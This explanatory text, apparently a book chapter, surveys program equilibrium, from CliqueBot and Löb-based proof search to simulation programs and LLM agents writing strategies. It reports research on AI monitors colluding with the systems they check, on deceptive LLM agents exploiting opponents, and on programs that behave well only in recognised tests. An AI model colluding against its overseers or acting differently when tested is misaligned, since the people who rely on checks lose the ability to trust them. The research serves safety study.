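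Timing may have been the greatest obstacle to an escape clause for the peg. In 1991, after hyperinflation, people would probably have seen any exit as another betrayal. By 1999 even discussing one was dangerous, and IMF staff avoided the subject partly because a leak might have started a run on the peso. Takagi and colleagues think that 1996 and 1997 may have been the last chance to leave without very high costs, since the interest gap was small and foreign money was plentiful. That would also have been the best time to add a clause, but the peg seemed secure and hardly anyone in power wanted to discuss how it might end.

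## Programs that read each other's code before they act

An escape clause would have made Argentina's guarantee depend on the value of the dollar. A guarantee can also depend on what another person does. Conditional commitments of this kind can solve the prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional commitment to cooperate leaves the player who makes it worse off.

Ann and Ben each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair.

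| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Ben does, Ann gets more by defecting, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for Ben. So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

In chicken, Ann gained by throwing away her steering wheel, but if she binds herself to cooperate here, Ben still prefers 5 to 3, so he defects and she gets 0 instead of 1. Suppose instead that she can bind herself to cooperate if Ben does and to defect if he doesn't. If Ben knows this, he is choosing between 3 and 1, so he cooperates.

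### Conditions that go round in circles

When both players make conditional commitments, those commitments may leave the outcome undetermined or contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) points out that if each player promises to copy the other's move, they might both cooperate or both defect, and the promises don't settle which. If Ann promises to copy Ben while Ben promises to do the opposite of Ann, no pair of moves fits both promises. Similarly, if two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, each would have to charge $50 less than the other, which is impossible.

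Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting move. For example, a shop can safely promise to match any lower price printed in a competitor's advertisement. If one shop advertises $500 and the other advertises $480, both charge $480.

Their other example is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other but are aggressive towards tough ones. With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers get their clients 3 each. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer gets only 1, because the other spouse's lawyer then becomes aggressive too. The lawyers only need to know each other's type, which they can find out before either acts.

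### A program that recognises its own text

A computer program can do the flexible lawyer's job more precisely, since its text determines what it will do in every case. Suppose that Ann and Ben each submit a program, each program receives the text of the other, and the programs then choose the moves. Ann's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. (Programmers know how to write a program that can reproduce its own text, so it can make this comparison.)

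If Ben submits the same program, the texts match and both players get 3. If he submits anything else, Ann's program defects, and the most he can get is 1. So neither player has a reason to change programs.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates only with copies of itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

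Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because no program earns more than 1 against one that always defects. So Ann should submit CliqueBot only if she expects Ben to submit exactly the same code.

Requiring the texts to match exactly makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of adding a comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect how the program runs. If Ben adds one, the texts no longer match and both players get 1. Two strangers who had the same idea but wrote different code for it would also get 1 each.

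### Proving or simulating what the other will do

A more robust program would respond to what the other program does rather than how its code is written. Bárász and colleagues studied programs that search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them. These programs cooperate if they find a proof and defect otherwise.

The search fails against a program that always defects, because a sound proof system can't prove something false. For the same reason, no opponent can get 5 by defecting against a program that cooperates only if its search succeeds. The search does succeed against a program that always cooperates, and both get 3.

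When the program meets a copy of itself, both cooperate, but the reason is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, removes the need for this chain. By the theorem, if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it had a proof, both copies would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Critch showed that the argument still works for programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

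The result depends on which move the program makes when it finds no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares this program, which defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate, with one that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Although the second program cooperates by default, two copies of it defect, by the same argument with the moves exchanged. When the two different programs meet, the first defects and the second cooperates. They must make opposite moves because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and the first program never cooperates with a defector. This result settled an open problem, and Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean.

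A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a solution in which the program cooperates without simulating with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two copies ends after 19 on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier one copies it. However, the program also cooperates 5% of the time with an opponent that always defects. That opponent averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, still much less than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, supporters of simulation consider it more robust and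 less mind-bending than searching for proofs.

### What conditional commitments can achieve

Kalai and colleagues proved that for any two-player game, there is a set of conditional commitment devices that lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs the game makes possible, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure if the other tried to minimize her payoff. They call this a folk theorem because it matches a well-known result of that name about repeated games. With the right devices, players can get the same benefits from playing once.

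In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee themselves a payoff of 1. The theorem therefore covers mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. It also covers a lottery with equal chances of mutual cooperation and of Ann defecting while Ben cooperates, which gives Ann an average of 4 and Ben 1.5. Ben would accept this if the alternative were 1, so conditional commitments can support very unequal bargains as well as fair ones.

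Neither player should be able to rig such a lottery. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which two players each get 2 if they both fight. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. They can average 5 each only by choosing at random which of them fights. One method is for the players, Ann and Ben, to each pick 0 or 1 at random. Ann fights if the numbers match, and Ben fights if they don't. As long as one player picks 0 and 1 with equal probability, the other can't change the odds.

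The theorem also requires the devices to be voluntary, in a stricter sense than the working definition uses. Each player must be able to play the original game without any device, and the other player's device must not be able to detect which move she then chooses. A rule that forced everyone to publish their code would not meet this requirement, even if players could choose which code to publish.

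### Giving up options before the game

Unconditional commitments can also help both players. *Commitment games* (Renou 2009) analyses two-stage games in which both players first decide at the same time which of their own options to give up, if any, and then play with the options that are left. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii 2022) illustrates this benefit with the following game, here with Ann choosing the row.

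| | Ben chooses *a* | Ben chooses *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses *a* | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann chooses *b* | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann prefers *b* whatever Ben does, and Ben wants to match her choice, so both choose *b* and get 1. If Ann gives up *b*, both choose *a* and get 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, giving up the option to defect would only leave Ann worse off, because Ben wants to defect even if he knows that she will cooperate. Renou finds, however, that being able to give up options can lead to efficient results when people play the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times.

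Giving up options gradually can help. In another of Ishii's games, each player has five options and gets 1 without commitments. A single round of commitments, without randomising, can raise this to 2 each. With four rounds, one player can get 9 and the other 10 in equilibrium. Ann first gives up her most tempting option, which makes it safe for Ben to give up two of his, and so on. If they had to give up these options all at once, Ann would want to keep her tempting option while Ben gave up his.

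### When inspection can fail

A conditional program needs to know what it is dealing with. Suppose that Ben shows Ann a cooperative program but secretly replaces it with one that always defects. Ann's inspection catches the substitution with probability *q*, in which case her program defects and he gets 1. Otherwise he gets 5. On average, cheating earns him

5(1 − *q*) + *q* = 5 − 4*q*.

Ben gets 3 by being honest, so he has no reason to cheat if *q* is at least one half. The threshold is one half because getting caught lowers his payoff by 2, and deceiving her successfully raises it by the same amount. If defecting against a cooperator gave him 9 instead of 5, she would have to catch him at least 75% of the time.

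Inspection can also reject honest programs. If each player's inspection does this 10% of the time, two honest players average 2.89 instead of 3, and *q* must be at least 53%.

If *q* is zero, reading code is useless. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other player but makes whatever move she likes, the pure-strategy equilibria produce the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect. Testing a program without reading its code has the same weakness if its owner can tell which situations are tests, because she can have the program cooperate in those and defect elsewhere.

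Duclaux and colleagues also simulated what happens between these extremes. They gave each of eight programs an imperfect signal of which program it was facing. A program cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removed. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, and at 0.48 all of these populations reached full cooperation. When programs required only 50% confidence, the threshold was 0.14 with one kind of signal and 0.07 with another.

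The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes rest on an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues see this result as promising but also as a warning. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and if the two can predict each other well enough, they may cooperate against the people relying on the check. Designers may therefore want to limit what the two systems can learn about each other.

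### Being readable and being bound

Leskelä treats this kind of readability as the most important part of commitment, because she judges an agent's commitment ability by how well others' model of the agent matches its own. She uses a separate term, "commitment mechanisms", for ways of binding oneself.

Program equilibrium needs code that is both public and fixed. Ben can read Ann's program to predict what it will do, and he can rely on the prediction because she can't change the program after submitting it. A program that always defects can be read too, but its owner gains nothing by publishing it. If Ann submits CliqueBot and Ben can't read it, she is bound by it, but he has no reason to cooperate.

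Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems will be readable in this way. Early writers on AI safety often imagined systems with compact, elegant designs that could check each other's source code. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as messy as brains, and a complete description of a brain doesn't necessarily help anyone understand it. She notes that researchers still mostly don't understand the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only 302 neurons and they have mapped the connections. AI systems with different designs and training might understand each other less well than people do, because people share an evolutionary history that helps them.

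She considers several ways around the problem. AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read, if this brought them enough trade. They might jointly build a much more capable arbitrator to judge whether each is sincere, though running it could take more resources than the extra cooperation is worth. Or they might rely on intermediaries. If A and C can't read each other but both trust B, B can vouch for each to the other.

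If verification takes effort from both sides, promises should be easier to make credible than threats. A trading partner has a reason to inspect a program that promises to cooperate, but the target of a threat would rather not look, just as Schelling's bargainer did better when letters couldn't reach him. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, which a target can understand without help.

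### Experiments with artificial agents

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether artificial agents can learn to use conditional commitments without reading any code. In each round, every agent proposes a move for itself, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise, each chooses freely.

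The agents learned by trial and error, each trying to maximise its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, they learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever there was no agreement. Agents that learned independently, without the chance to commit, soon settled on mutual defection, as did agents that could offer each other payments. In another game, where one player could gain 2 by making the other lose 1, the agents learned to take turns when they could commit to several moves at once.

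The method also worked for larger groups. Groups of 2, 3, 5 and 10 agents played a game in which contributions to a common pool grow by half and everyone then shares the pool equally. In a group of ten, an agent gets back only 0.15 for each unit it contributes, so it does better by contributing nothing. With a training rule that favoured proposals from which everyone gained, the agents accepted more than 99% of joint proposals, and most of them learned to contribute. But the experimenters' software enforced every agreement, so the results show only that agents can learn to use a perfectly reliable device and leave open whether they could build one.

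Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models read and write the programs. They first tested reading by showing models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, classified 88.0% of the strategies correctly with comments and revealing strategy names removed, and 84.2% with every name in the code scrambled. Some weaker models were right less than half the time unless they reasoned step by step.

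Ann needed to catch only half of Ben's substitutions, but the 84% figure doesn't establish that she would. The people who wrote those 239 strategies weren't trying to mislead anyone, while a cheat would choose the program that inspectors were most likely to misread.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

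The researchers also modelled populations in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over.

These results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than they might seem, because each match had ten rounds and a program could reward or punish its opponent for earlier moves without reading any code. The agents' programs increasingly did this, and they analysed the opponent's code much less after the first match. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and came to resemble tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

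*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs. This is more practical than searching for formal proofs, but it loses the guarantee that a program can't be exploited if it has proved that its opponent will cooperate.

### Whether the code that was read is the code that runs

All of this assumes that Ben runs the program he showed Ann. He can assure her by running it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain. Many computers hold copies of the blockchain and check what the program does, so Ben can't quietly replace it. He can also use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip designed so that even the computer's owner can't alter it. The chip can produce a cryptographic certificate identifying the program it is running, which Ann can compare with the code she has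 read.

Trusted hardware is already practical for large AI models. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a measured slowdown of at most 7% on one type of Nvidia chip. But it also lists attacks that have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing the timing of its operations or its use of memory. Ann also has to trust the manufacturer, since the certificate is reliable only if the chip that produced it is.

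*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to guarantee that a program runs as promised. The first is a cryptographic proof that the computation was correct, which removes the need to trust the operator. At the time, this slowed down a model the size of GPT-2, a small model, by a factor of 10 to 20. The second, more common at the time, is to monitor the program and penalise cheating afterwards.

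Penalties have the same limits as the house buyer's forfeit. Suppose Ben leaves a deposit that he loses if someone later discovers he cheated, and cheating has a 40% chance of being discovered. If cheating gains him 2, a deposit above 5 deters him. But if he gets one chance to gain 47, the deposit would have to be above 117.5. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work badly when very large gains are possible, and mention incidents in which people lost $20 million because someone exploited such an imbalance between gain and penalty.

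A program can also run as written and still leave its owner worse off. On a blockchain, whoever decides the order of transactions can see a large purchase coming, buy first, and sell at the higher price that the purchase causes. Sun and colleagues expect similar problems wherever AI agents rely on a mediator who sees their commitments before those commitments take effect. They also point out that agents may feed false information into a contract that works perfectly.

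A certificate also doesn't cover anything outside the program. Ben's program may cooperate with Ann's while another program that he started earlier and never mentioned undoes the result. Leskelä recognises this as a counterexample to her definition, because Ben could give Ann an accurate model of himself without mentioning processes that no longer depend on him. But she thinks requiring agents to disclose everything relevant would be impossibly strict, since even tiny differences in what they believe could matter in unpredictable ways.
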